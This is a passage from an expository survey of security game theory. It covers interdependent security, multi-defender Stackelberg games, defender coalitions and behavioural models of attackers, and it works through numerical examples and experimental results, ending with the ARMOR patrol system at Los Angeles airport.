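*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studied the first effect using airlines that decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening catches every bomb in the bags an airline checks in itself, but the airline has no time to examine bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a transferred bag that nobody had inspected at Frankfurt or London.

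Suppose there are two airlines. Each loses a plane to a bomb in its own bags with probability *p* = 0.2 if it doesn't screen, and to a bomb in a bag transferred from the other airline with probability *q* = 0.3 if the other doesn't screen. Screening costs 16. The loss *L* is 100, and a second bomb adds nothing to it. These risks are far higher than real airlines face, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

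| First airline's expected loss, second airline's | Second screens | Second doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First screens** | 16, 16 | 46, 20 |
| **First doesn't** | 20, 46 | 44, 44 |

If the other airline screens, screening prevents an expected loss of pL = 20. If the other doesn't, screening is worth less, because 30% of the time a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway. It then prevents an expected loss of

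pL(1 − q) = 20 × 0.7 = 14.

Whatever the other airline does, an airline should therefore screen if screening costs less than 14 and not screen if it costs more than 20. Between 14 and 20 there are two equilibria, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does. At a cost of 16, each airline loses 16 in the first and 44 in the second. Both prefer the first, but if neither is screening, an airline that starts alone raises its own loss from 44 to 46.

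If screening cost 30, the airlines would face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and someone would have to force them to screen. At a cost of 16, each airline will screen if it believes the other will.

The incentive to protect can be weaker in computer networks than among airlines, because a bag goes to only one other airline while a virus can spread to every machine. If *m* other machines on the network are unprotected, protecting a machine is worth pL(1 − q)^m to its owner. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *L* is 100 and *q*, the probability that an unprotected machine infects any given other, is 0.1. Protection is then worth 18 to an owner with one unprotected neighbour, 7.7 to an owner with nine and 0.11 to an owner with 49.

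The same arithmetic can help defenders when companies differ. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions under which a few investors tip the rest into investing. Suppose three companies on such a network face protection costs of 17, 17 and 19. Protection is worth 16.2 to a company with two unprotected neighbours, so nobody buys it. If someone pays the first company slightly more than 0.8 to protect itself, protection becomes worth 18 to the second company, which buys it, and then 20 to the third, which also buys it. The first company would now keep its protection without the payment, because with no unprotected neighbours its protection is worth 20 too.

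On a larger network, the best company to pay depends on which companies are connected to each other. *BRAID* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the equilibria of such games, so that analysts can find members with too little protection and see how the others would respond if the cost of protection changed.

### Weakest links and best shots

How much one member's effort matters to the others depends on what the attacker needs to succeed. In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags distinguish three kinds of system in which all members suffer the same attack.

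| System | Level of protection for everyone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakest link** | The lowest that any member chooses | One weak password lets an intruder into a private network |
| **Best shot** | The highest that any member chooses | A censor has to remove every copy of a document |
| **Total effort** | The average | An attacker slows down a file transfer shared among many computers |

In a weakest-link system, nobody gains by investing more in protection than the least careful member does. Any common level of protection, including a very low one, can therefore be an equilibrium if protection is cheap enough.

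In a best-shot system, members are tempted to leave the work to someone else. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world is positive-sum?* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a shared system is safe if either of two independent measures works. Each player values safety at *V* and pays (c/2)x² for a measure that works with probability *x*. When *V* is less than *c*, the only equilibrium is

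x = V/(V + c).

With *V* at 10 and *c* at 30, each measure works 25% of the time, the system is safe 44% of the time and each player nets 3.4. If the players could agree on 40% each, the system would be safe 64% of the time and each would net 4. Even without an agreement, they would do better than 3.4 if each assumed the other would do nothing. Each would then choose 33% and net 3.9, because this pessimism offsets the temptation to free ride. If protection were cheap enough, the same pessimism would lead them to pay for more protection than they need.

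### Do people find the better equilibrium?

In *Interdependent security experiments*, Shafran (2010) tested a game with two equilibria on 95 students. In the basic version, each member of a group of seven received 30 cents a round, could lose 24 of them, and could pay 4 cents for protection. Without protection, the chance of a loss was 40% if nobody else was protected and 28% if everybody else was. With protection, those chances fell to 38% and 8%. Protection was therefore worth its price only if at least five of the other six also bought it.

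Everybody buying and nobody buying were both equilibria, but groups reached either in only about 3% of the first 15 rounds. The students seemed to respond more to luck than to one another. Those who suffered a loss without protection were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it in the next round. It made no detectable difference whether protection would have been the better choice in the previous round. When Shafran made both options free but kept the same average payoffs, groups reached an equilibrium in 10% of rounds, so part of the difficulty was weighing a certain cost against a risk.

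Shafran also compared two subsidies. Halving the price for everyone meant a student needed only three others to buy protection rather than five, and purchases rose by about 26 percentage points. The other subsidy in effect gave two of the seven members free protection, in the hope of tipping the rest. Purchases by the other five rose by only 6 to 9 points, which may have been chance. Tipping, which works with three calculating companies, was weak among students who weren't sure what the others would do. Counting the free protection, though, each subsidy produced about 20 extra cases of protection per dollar.

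*Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007) found that groups very often failed to coordinate when everyone chose at once, but did better when players could decide for themselves who moved first. An early mover's investment shows the others that they won't be investing alone. People also coordinated on security more often when their own investment could prevent the largest single threat to them.

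In Grossklags, Christin and Chuang's *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, players could also insure themselves, for example by making backups. Each player's protection was only as effective as that of the least protected player, while insurance reduced a player's own losses whatever the others chose. The two cost the same, so everyone protecting fully and everyone insuring fully were both equilibria with equal payoffs, but insurance was safer because it didn't depend on the other players.

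Seven people played for 150 rounds in groups of two or three, without knowing the rules that linked them. None of the three groups settled into either equilibrium. In one, both players ended up with strong protection but still paid for a good deal of insurance. In another, one player kept up protection that a partner's neglect had made useless. Seven people are too few to show what is typical, but it is easy to imagine a company making the second mistake when it can't see how careless its partners are.

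### When protection sends the attacker elsewhere

A burglar can respond to an alarm by choosing another house, whereas in the airline model the number of bombs doesn't depend on who screens. Suppose a burglar will rob one of ten identical houses, causing a loss of 100, and avoids any house with a visible alarm. An alarm costs 12. Each household expects to lose 10, so nobody buys one. If an insurer then makes two households install alarms, the other eight expect to lose 12.5 each, and an alarm becomes worth buying. Each new alarm raises the risk for the remaining houses, until all ten households have alarms and have spent 120 to prevent a loss of 100. As in the airline model, there are two equilibria, but here the better one is where nobody buys an alarm.

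Hidden protection has the opposite effect, because the burglar can't avoid it. Kunreuther and Heal cite Ayres and Levitt's study of LoJack, a concealed device for tracing stolen cars. In high-crime areas, each additional device benefited society by up to 15 times its cost, but its owner received less than a tenth of that benefit. People therefore buy too few hidden devices and may buy too many visible ones.

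Lou and Vorobeychik, in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, extend the Stackelberg security game to several competing defenders. The defenders choose their coverage at the same time. The attacker sees it and strikes the least protected target, breaking ties at random.

Suppose ten companies each have one server, a successful attack costs its victim 10, and round-the-clock protection of a server costs 2. If every server is protected half the time, each company has a one in ten chance of being the target. A company that raises its coverage to 51% pays only 0.02 more and escapes the attack. The others respond by raising theirs, and the only equilibrium is for all ten to protect their servers all the time. Together they spend 20 to prevent a single loss of 10. With *n* companies, a loss of *v* and a protection cost of *c*, their total spending is nc/v times the loss they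 would suffer without any protection, as long as *v* lies between *c* and *nc*.

If round-the-clock protection costs 12 instead, there is no equilibrium. At full protection, each company would rather leave its server unprotected and lose 10. But if they all did that, each could escape the attack with a tiny amount of protection, and the competition would start again. Lou and Vorobeychik therefore look for the approximate equilibrium in which companies have the least to gain by switching. In it, each company covers its server 83% of the time and could gain at most 0.17 by switching. Together, the ten companies lose about 102, roughly ten times what they would lose with no protection.

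The game is more likely to have no equilibrium when companies have several servers. If protection costs 2 per server, a company with six would pay 12 to protect them all but lose only 10 by leaving them unprotected, because the attacker strikes just one.

Lou and Vorobeychik found that in a more general model, the ratio between the equilibrium and the best outcome usually approaches a constant as the number of defenders grows. But defenders still waste more in total with each one added. The ratio stays down because the model also includes the value of the targets that nobody attacks, which grows with the number of defenders.

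### When defenders share the same targets

In Lou and Vorobeychik's models, each defender guards only its own targets. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) lets every defender guard any target, as when several countries patrol the same waters. The defenders all want every attack to fail, but they disagree about which targets matter most.

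If several targets are equally attractive to an attacker, a single defender can choose which one is attacked by guarding it slightly less. Several defenders may try to send the attacker to different places. Suppose two countries each have one patrol boat and two ports, the attacker finds all four ports equally attractive, and each country cares mostly about its own ports. If both boats divide their time among all four ports, either country can send the attacker to a foreign port by guarding that port slightly less. If both do this, neither knows where the attacker will strike.

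Gan and colleagues therefore assume that each defender is pessimistic and expects the attacker to choose whichever tied target is worst for that defender. The countries can then reach an equilibrium in which each divides its boat's time between its own two ports. Neither country has any protection to withdraw from a foreign port, and moving its boat away from one of its own ports would attract an attack on that port.

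An exact equilibrium does not always exist, because a smaller shift in coverage may always be slightly better. The same problem arises with a single defender who expects ties to go against it. Gan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a game has an exact equilibrium. However, if all defenders want every attack to fail, then for any chosen amount, however small, there is an approximate equilibrium in which no defender can gain more than that amount by changing its strategy. A fast method finds arrangements close to the limit of these equilibria as the amount shrinks to zero.

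### Defender coalitions

Defenders who act separately sometimes waste effort by guarding the same target. If two defenders have one guard each and divide their time equally among three targets, each target is covered 5/9 of the time. If they coordinate so that the guards are never at the same target, coverage rises to 2/3.

Mutzari, Gan and Kraus (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, ask when cooperation among defenders is stable. The defenders can pool their guards but can't pay one another. A group's gain from leaving depends on how the others react, so the usual definition of the core isn't enough. Mutzari and colleagues use the α-core, in which a group leaves only if all its members would gain no matter what the remaining defenders do, including trying to punish them.

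They prove that some arrangement with all the defenders in one coalition is always stable in this sense, at least as a limit of approximate solutions. A fast method finds this arrangement by first computing the coverage that a single defender with all the guards would choose. Each defender in turn then assigns its guards to the target it would least like attacked until that target has its planned coverage, and moves on to the next target. No other arrangement would make every defender better off.

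Finding all the stable arrangements is much harder. Even with two defenders, it is NP-hard to decide whether any arrangement without the full coalition is stable. Checking whether one group would leave is quick, but *n* defenders can form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which is more than a billion for 30 defenders. There are far fewer cases to check if the defenders fall into a few types whose members have the same preferences.

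Stability here depends on what happens after a group leaves. In the arrangement that the method finds, at least one deserter fails to gain if the remaining defenders just leave their own guards where they were. But the remaining defenders may prefer to move their guards once their partners have gone, and Mutzari and colleagues acknowledge that the threat to leave them in place may not be credible. They also cite earlier work showing that when defenders have different priorities, often no mechanism can get them all to cooperate voluntarily.

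In the example with four ports, pessimism about ties also leads both countries to expect an attack on their own ports, although the attacker will strike only one. A tiny error about the attacker's preferences can break the tie and completely change both countries' losses. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, instead assume that the attacker chooses with some randomness. Targets of nearly equal value to the attacker are about equally likely to be attacked, and clearly worse ones are very unlikely to be. Quantal response is one example, but the results don't require that formula.

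With this change, small errors about the attacker have small effects. An approximate equilibrium and a stable coalition of all the defenders still exist, and the defenders can do substantially better than under the pessimistic assumption. But stricter versions of the core can be empty, including the γ-core, which the earlier paper had suggested as an alternative to relying on revenge. Cooperation among all the defenders may therefore last only if those who stay are willing to punish those who leave.

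### Lending resources to an ally

Two defenders who care only about their own systems can sometimes help each other without a joint plan. In a coalitional Blotto game, each defender fights a separate Blotto contest against the same attacker, who sees both defenders' budgets and then divides its own between the two contests. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) studies what happens when one defender gives part of its budget to the other and some of the transfer is lost.

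In an example based on theirs, the first company has 50 staff hours to protect servers worth 100, the second has 150 hours to protect servers worth 120, and the attacker has 100 hours. As in General Lotto, each player has to stay within its budget only on average. The second company lends the first company 20 hours, but 6 of these are lost because its staff don't know the first company's systems.

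| | Before the loan | After the loan |
|---|---|---|
| **Hours of first company, second company** | 50, 150 | 64, 130 |
| **Attacker's hours against first, second** | 79, 21 | 83, 17 |
| **Value kept by first, second** | 31.6, 111.6 | 38.4, 112.3 |

The first company gains because it has more hours. The second gains slightly because the attacker moves some effort away from it. Both before and after the loan, the attacker puts more hours into attacking the first company than the company puts into defense. When the attacker has that advantage, an extra hour of attack wins more against a defender with more hours, so the loan makes the first company a better use of the attacker's time.

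In this example, both companies can benefit only if more than about 51% of the lent hours arrive. In other games, a much smaller fraction is enough. The lender is always the company with more hours per unit of value it protects. If no hours are lost, the two companies can almost always find a transfer that raises their combined result, but with losses, many games have no such transfer.

Throwing hours away never helps, but Paarporn and Marden explain that a defender can sometimes gain by surrendering part of what it owns to the attacker. The rest then becomes less attractive, so the attacker turns to the other defender. The loan helps both companies, whereas the surrender can shift the harm to a neighbour, as a visible burglar alarm does. Both work only if the attacker notices the change before dividing its hours and the defenders know the attacker's budget well enough to predict its response.

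### Insurance, subsidies and shared information

Whether defenders need encouragement to spend more depends on which of the two effects is stronger. In the airline example, where screening costs 16, a fine of slightly more than 2 for not screening makes screening the better choice whatever the other airline does. Both airlines then screen, so neither pays the fine. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but someone would have to pay it to both airlines. Neither measure would help Lou and Vorobeychik's ten companies, which all protect themselves too much already.

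Insurance helps the airlines only if the insurer takes both into account. If one airline doesn't screen, the other's insurer can offer a discount of at most 14 for screening, which doesn't cover the cost. A single insurer for both could require both to screen, and would save 44 on each airline. Making airlines liable for the damage their bags do elsewhere would also work in theory, but it would require tracing a bomb to a particular bag, which took investigators months of forensic work after Lockerbie. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could instead refuse transfers from airlines that don't screen.

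Sharing information about attacks may help even where extra protection would only divert them to other targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a company that uses AI to defend several systems against an attacker who also uses AI. If the company can apply everything it learns from an attack on one system to the others, adding systems doesn't weaken its defence. If it can't and must divide its spending among them, the protection of each system falls towards zero as the number of systems grows.

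Bono argues that the same holds between companies, since no single company sees enough to recognize a campaign against many of them. Each would then spend too much on its own defence, which partly redirects the attacker, and too little on sharing what it knows. This is plausible, but Bono's formal model has only one defender, and he does not derive the result for several. When an intruder arrives through a compromised supplier, sharing can help customers detect what the intruder does next, but only after the intruder is inside their networks.

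## Do people attack and defend as the models predict?

Most of the calculations so far assume that players choose without error. The experiments on inspections, resets, shared protection and poaching suggest that people make mistakes, but that these mistakes follow a pattern. For example, poachers offered to collude less and less often as collusion became less profitable, whereas the theory predicted that they would stop suddenly. If a formula can describe such mistakes, a defender can plan for them.

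### Better choices, more often

The usual formula is quantal response, which Wu and colleagues used to infer an attacker's payoffs. If u(t) is the attacker's expected payoff from target *t*, the probability of an attack there is

q(t) = exp(λu(t)) / Σ exp(λu(j)),

where the sum runs over all targets and *λ* is the attacker's precision. Suppose three targets are worth 4, 3 and 1 to the attacker after allowing for the guards.

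| Precision | Target worth 4 | Target worth 3 | Target worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying all three payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying *λ* by ten, so an estimate of *λ* means little without the payoff scale. The formula also gives odd results when targets are duplicated. If a company replaces the server worth 4 with two identical ones worth 4 each, the probability that an attacker with a precision of 1 attacks one of them rises from 0.71 to 0.83.

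In a quantal response equilibrium, both sides choose this way, and each correctly anticipates how often the other will err.

### When an attack becomes more effective

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each side's probability of choosing each action depends only on the other side's payoffs, which is why a harsher penalty did not change the attack rate in the inspection game. In *Bilateral Conflict*, Holt and Palfrey (2022) tested a similar prediction on 96 students. One student chose between two attacks while another chose which attack to prepare for, and the defender lost whatever the attacker gained.

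| Attacker's gain | Defender prepares for attack 1 | Defender prepares for attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack 1, weak version** | 2 | 8 |
| **Attack 1, strong version** | 6 | 12 |
| **Attack 2** | 7 | 4 |

The strong version adds 4 to the attacker's gain whatever the defender does. Because the addition is the same for both defences, the attack rate that leaves the defender indifferent between them stays at one third. In equilibrium, the defender instead prepares for attack 1 more often, 89% of the time rather than 44%.

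Half of the students played this game in fixed pairs, with 20 rounds of each version. The other half played a game in which the strong version doubled the gains from 3 and 6 to 6 and 12. Nash equilibrium then predicts that attackers will use the improved attack less.

| Gains from attack 1 | Nash prediction for its use | Quantal response prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 33% | 36% | 33% |
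| 6 and 12 (same students) | 33% | 59% | 59% |
| 3 and 6 | 50% | 41% | 49% |
| 6 and 12 (same students) | 33% | 59% | 63% |

Attackers used the better attack more in both games. Defenders in the first game responded to the change, but too little. They prepared for attack 1 in 81% of rounds rather than 89%, which left it more profitable than attack 2. Nash equilibrium predicted behavior well in the weak versions, and was more accurate than quantal response in the third row. Holt and Palfrey chose the precision of 0.7 to fit these same results, which makes quantal response look more accurate than it otherwise would. But in the first game, quantal response predicts an increase at any precision, so that correct prediction doesn't depend on the fit.

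The choice of model also matters to a defender who tries to infer payoffs from behaviour. When Holt and Palfrey treated the gains of 7 and 4 from attack 2 as unknown and estimated them from the students' choices, they got 7.1 and 3.7 with quantal response, and 7.6 and 3.1 with Nash equilibrium.

Outside the laboratory, Nash equilibrium has had some success. Holt and Palfrey describe a study by Blair and colleagues of rebel attacks on oil facilities in Africa. In its simplest model, a refinery worth *θ* times as much as a pipeline draws 1/(1 + *θ*) of the attacks, as target A in the guard's game, worth twice as much as B, drew one attack in three. As predicted, the rebels concentrated on pipelines, the less critical targets. But nobody knows the rebels' payoffs, so it is hard to tell from the data whether quantal response would fit better.

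### Defending against an opponent who learns

In *Security under Uncertainty*, Moisan and Gonzalez (2017) had 927 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk defend a network against one of three computer programs for 100 rounds. In each round, the defender chose whether to monitor the network, and the program chose whether to attack. Defenders started with 200 points. They lost 2 points if they monitored and no attack came, gained 3 on average if they monitored and were attacked, and lost 10 if an attack came while they weren't monitoring.

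| Program's strategy | Best possible final score, on average | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax: attack at random, 2 times in 15 | 67 | 67 |
| Attack at random, half the time | 250 | 156 |
| Learn: best reply to the defender's past choices | 396 | 132 |

The people facing the learning program did worse than those facing the coin-tosser, although they could have done much better. The program always responded to past moves, so a defender who worked this out could have predicted its next move and countered it.

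Moisan and Gonzalez conclude that automated defences should adapt to their opponents, and that randomized ones may be less effective against people. Their figures support only part of this. The learning program did better than the one that tossed a coin, but the minimax program, which also randomizes, took 133 points from the average defender, about twice as many as the learning program did. Defenders could not learn to do better against the minimax program, because every way of playing against it earns the same on average.

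Uncertainty about payoffs made the learning program harder to beat. Defenders finished with 163 points when told that monitoring during an attack brought a fixed gain of 3, 124 when told that monitoring fails 35% of the time, and 107 when the failure rate was unknown. The average payoffs were the same in all three cases. Moisan and Gonzalez therefore suggest giving security analysts a single estimate of what each outcome is worth.

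### Distorted probabilities

Quantal response allows for errors but assumes that people judge the odds correctly on average. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes systematic distortions. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight that someone gives to a probability *p* is

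w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α),

where an *α* of 1 means no distortion. With *α* at 0.5, a 5% chance feels like 18% and a 73% chance like 57%.

Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, tested whether this distortion affects how people protect a network. They gave each of 91 students at Purdue University 24 units of defence to divide among the links of a small network. In one version, two routes led to a critical machine. Each route had two links of its own, and both ended in the same link. Putting *x* units on a link stopped an attack there with probability 1 − exp(−x/18.2). A computerized attacker saw how the student had divided the units and took the weaker route.

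The best plan puts everything on the shared link and stops 73% of attacks. A student who put 4 units there and 5 on each of the other links would have only 14 units on either route, and would stop 54%. Students who distort probabilities overrate spreading the units, because a single unit stops 5% of attacks but seems to stop more. Even so, a student with *α* at 0.5 should put about 17 units on the shared link.

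Only 26% of the students put all their units there. About 40% put in less than even a severe distortion could justify, so distortion alone can't explain their choices. Many students spread their units evenly. In another version, 46% put an average of more than one unit on a link that needed no protection. Others preferred to stop the attacker near the start or near the end, although they saw only the final result.

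Woods and colleagues also measured each student's *α* in a separate task. Students with less distortion put more on the shared link, but the correlation was only 0.26. They also made fewer of the mistakes that distortion can't explain, so the measure probably captures general ability too. Distortion is therefore at most a minor part of the explanation. A company checking its own budget might first ask whether it has made the simpler error of spreading money evenly over systems that don't matter equally. In *Morshed*, Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020) study how to guide biased decision-makers towards better investments in connected systems.

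### How attackers weigh the guards

To work out an expected payoff, an attacker has to multiply rewards and penalties by probabilities. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suggest that people use something simpler. In their model, the attacker's subjective utility for a target is a weighted sum,

û = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty,

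and this sum replaces the expected payoff in the quantal response formula, with *λ* set to 1. The penalty is a negative number. From the choices of 33 people, Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Ten more percentage points of coverage therefore put an attacker off about as much as a reward that is 2.7 points smaller.

The two formulas can predict different targets. Suppose target A has a guard half the time, with a reward of 9 and a penalty of −1 for the attacker, while B has a guard 10% of the time, with a reward of 3 and a penalty of −5. The attacker's expected payoff is 4 at A and 2.2 at B. With a *λ* of 0.76, an earlier estimate for paid volunteers, ordinary quantal response predicts that 80% of attackers choose A. The subjective version predicts that 75% choose B, because B is rarely guarded.

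Nguyen and colleagues compared both formulas with the choices people made in 100 other games. The subjective version of quantal response did best, but it fitted the choices in only 51% of the games. A longer formula that included the defender's payoffs fitted them in 44%, and ordinary quantal response in 8%.

### Planning for mistakes

A defender who expects the attacker to make mistakes should plan differently, especially when some targets matter far more to the defender than to the attacker. In an earlier example, one guard protected targets A, B and C, which were worth 10, 8 and 5 to the attacker. The defender lost 20, 5 and 1 respectively if they were attacked while unguarded. The strong Stackelberg strategy made all three equally attractive and relied on the attacker to choose C. A quantal attacker splits attacks evenly among equally attractive targets, however high the precision, so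 a third of the attacks are on A.

The table compares that strategy with four others. The quantal attacker has a precision of 0.76.

| Defence | Guard's time at A, B, C | Loss to a perfectly rational attacker | Loss to a quantal attacker | Largest loss at any target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong Stackelberg** | 53%, 41%, 6% | 0.94 | 4.43 | 9.41 |
| **C left open as a lure** | 56%, 44%, 0% | 1.00 | 3.74 | 8.89 |
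| **Best against the quantal attacker** | 68%, 32%, 0% | 3.40 | 2.78 | 6.40 |
| **Robust (MATCH)** | 70%, 30%, 0% | 3.49 | 2.80 | 6.05 |
| **Minimax** | 80%, 20%, 0% | 4.00 | 3.25 | 4.00 |

Planning for the quantal attacker moves the guard towards A, where a mistaken attack would do the most harm. But a perfectly rational attacker would then strike B every time, and the defender would lose 3.40 instead of 0.94. If more than about 29% of attackers were perfectly rational, the defender would do better to leave C open as a lure. A skilled attacker might also make deliberate mistakes for a while so that the defender underestimates its precision, much as other attackers pretended to have different aims.

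MATCH is a robust method that needs no formula for the attacker's mistakes. It limits what a mistake can do to the defender. If *L* is the defender's loss, *u* the attacker's payoff and *b* the attacker's best target, then every other target *t* must satisfy

L(t) − L(b) ≤ β[u(b) − u(t)].

With *β* at 1, as in the table, a mistake that loses the attacker 2 can add at most 2 to the defender's loss. MATCH's plan is close to the behavioural plan here, but it wouldn't be in every game.

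Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, point out that ARMOR and similar systems assumed perfectly rational attackers. Holt and Palfrey report that Yang's team had 40 paid volunteers attack a simulated Los Angeles airport, and that a defence designed for attackers who follow quantal response usually did best. Pita and colleagues then compared that defence with MATCH in more than 100 games and found that MATCH did better.

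Nguyen and colleagues reversed the result again by using subjective utility. In 22 games with eight targets and three guards, their defence did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and worse in one. When they gave MATCH the same subjective utilities and a carefully chosen *β*, it improved, and their defence then did better in only five games and worse in three. They had picked games in which the methods recommended different defences, so the choice of method probably matters less in a typical game.

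Estimates from one game also carried over imperfectly to another. In games with 24 targets and nine guards, the old weights beat MATCH eight times and lost three times. After Nguyen and colleagues estimated new weights from 388 choices in the larger games, the new weights won eleven times and lost once. A transit agency dealing with fare dodgers sees enough attacks to collect that much data, but a company that suffers two break-ins a year does not.

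### A wrong model of the attacker

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the behavioural model is wrong. They simulated a network of 16 machines with real software vulnerabilities, where the defender chooses which machine to protect with a decoy. The strong Stackelberg strategy left five machines tied as the attacker's best target. Its predicted loss was 76.9, but it lost about 77.4 against quantal attackers because they did not break ties in the defender's favour. When the researchers scored the same vulnerabilities with an older method, the gap between predicted and actual loss was about 17.

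The defence computed for a quantal attacker did better in all 144 combinations of assumed and true precision, even when the defender's estimate was wrong by a factor of 100. Rahman and colleagues also tried one such defence, without adjusting it, on 18 attackers who followed various rules. It did better than the Stackelberg strategy against 12 of them, about the same against two, and slightly worse against the other four. Those four chose the single best target either almost always or whenever they weren't choosing at random.

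In the network they describe in most detail, though, planning for mistakes helped only a little under the standard payoffs. It reduced a loss of about 77 by at most 0.49 against quantal attackers and by about 1.1 against an attacker who settled near-ties in the way worst for the defender. Their headline gains of 46% to 175% come from separate simulations with other payoffs. The results show that the method tolerates errors in the model, but they don't show how real attackers err, because no people took part. In a smaller network of eight machines, the most damaging attacker was a moderately confused one rather than a perfect one, because its mistakes made it harder to steer.

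### Planning for the worst

A company may plan for the worst case because it faces many attackers with different skills and aims, and any description of them may be wrong. Woods and colleagues explain that a defender can prepare for a single sophisticated attacker who sees the defence and picks its weakest point. This guarantees a minimum level of security against any attacker. In the example with three targets, the minimax plan never loses more than 4 on average, and against the quantal attacker it loses only 0.47 more than the plan designed for that attacker.

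In a zero-sum game, planning for a perfectly rational attacker is the same as planning for the worst case. In other games, the strong Stackelberg strategy relies on steering the attacker to a target whose loss the defender can tolerate. Of the strategies in the table, it has the largest possible loss. Experiments in which it does badly are therefore evidence against relying on the attacker to choose rationally, but little evidence against minimax.

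Minimax also has a drawback when the worst case is unlikely. If target A were a bank vault that no attacker could open without inside help, a guard who spent 80% of the time there would neglect B for little benefit. The sensible choice depends on the stakes and on how much the defender knows. When attacks are frequent and minor, a defender can fit a behavioural model, tolerate its errors and correct it. When one attack could be catastrophic, a guarantee matters more. Methods like MATCH suit a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs fairly well but has few past attacks to learn from.

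### Paid volunteers and skilled attackers

Almost all of these experiments used students or people doing small online tasks. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit on their 22 games. The experts had a precision of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the volunteers. With targets worth 4, 3 and 1, the experts would choose the best one 68% of the time and the volunteers 64%.

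The behavioural defence, still using the volunteers' weights, outperformed DOBSS, which is designed for a perfectly rational attacker, in all 22 games, 19 of them significantly. Its advantage over MATCH was smaller than before, with six significant wins and three losses. Experts evidently make mistakes too. But they played the same simple game as the volunteers, with every payoff and probability on the screen, so the test measured their ability to weigh odds rather than to break into networks.

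Recent experiments come closer to real attacks. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network of about 40 machines. Two of the experiments included traps designed to trigger particular biases. For example, one file contained hints about passwords that offered a faster way in but a higher risk of detection, and other traps encouraged attackers to persist with a dead end. Aggarwal, Venkatesan and colleagues had complained in *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers’ Network Exploitation Activities* that no public data of this kind existed. Beltz and colleagues have now released the data from their experiments.

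*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 of these professionals. Before the attack, each had taken tests of reflective thinking, appetite for risk and resistance to being swayed by how a choice is worded. People who scored higher on reflective thinking scanned the network less and moved between machines more. An increase of one standard deviation in the score went with 2.3 times as much movement relative to scanning. Neither the attackers' expertise nor the presence of the traps made a significant difference to the techniques they used.

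That is discouraging for anyone hoping to defend a network with such traps, but with groups of 17 and 16 people, only a large effect would have shown up. The links with personality are uncertain too. A language model labelled the techniques from network alerts, and the counts varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model allows for. Such extra variation normally makes effects look more certain than they are, although Kim and colleagues say it makes their tests more cautious.

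Other work on attackers' biases is at an early stage. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) randomly assigned people to tasks designed to reveal either loss aversion or the tendency to stop searching after finding one flaw, and notes that little research on either bias covers attackers.

None of these studies of professionals estimated a precision or compared the attackers' choices with an equilibrium. To do either, researchers would need to know what each attacker believed about the defences and how much they valued each outcome. In the games with eight targets, players make mistakes by misjudging odds shown on the screen. Intruders in a real network more often make mistakes because they don't know where the defences are, and they may have weeks to find out. The 0.91 from the intelligence experts could therefore be too high for a criminal on the first day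 of an intrusion and too low for the same criminal a month later.

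## Have these models improved security in practice?

These models are harder to test in the field than in the laboratory, where researchers set the payoffs and count the attacks. A defender in the field has to estimate the payoffs and may go years without an attack. Several police forces and agencies have used Stackelberg models to plan patrols, but the evidence from these deployments is uneven.

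### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

The Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR in August 2007 to decide when and on which roads into the airport to set up vehicle checkpoints. From November they also used it to assign dog units to the eight terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how the program builds a Bayesian Stackelberg game for each time slot, solves it with DOBSS and draws one assignment at random with the resulting probabilities. In the largest game, the police had 784 ways to assign the dogs. They asked for the model to include at least four types of attacker.

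The payoffs came from long consultations with airport safety experts, who had data on passenger numbers at different times of day. According to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the payoffs ultimately reflected how many lives an attack could take. For the checkpoints, the payoffs also depended on the type of attacker and on the traffic, because officers are less likely to catch someone on a busy road. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker who gets caught may still gain from the publicity.

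Officers could override a schedule, and the program warned them if they ruled out a likely assignment or forced an unlikely one. In practice they left the schedules alone. However, they disliked the first schedules for dog patrols, which were too detailed to let them respond to events, and preferred a less detailed version.

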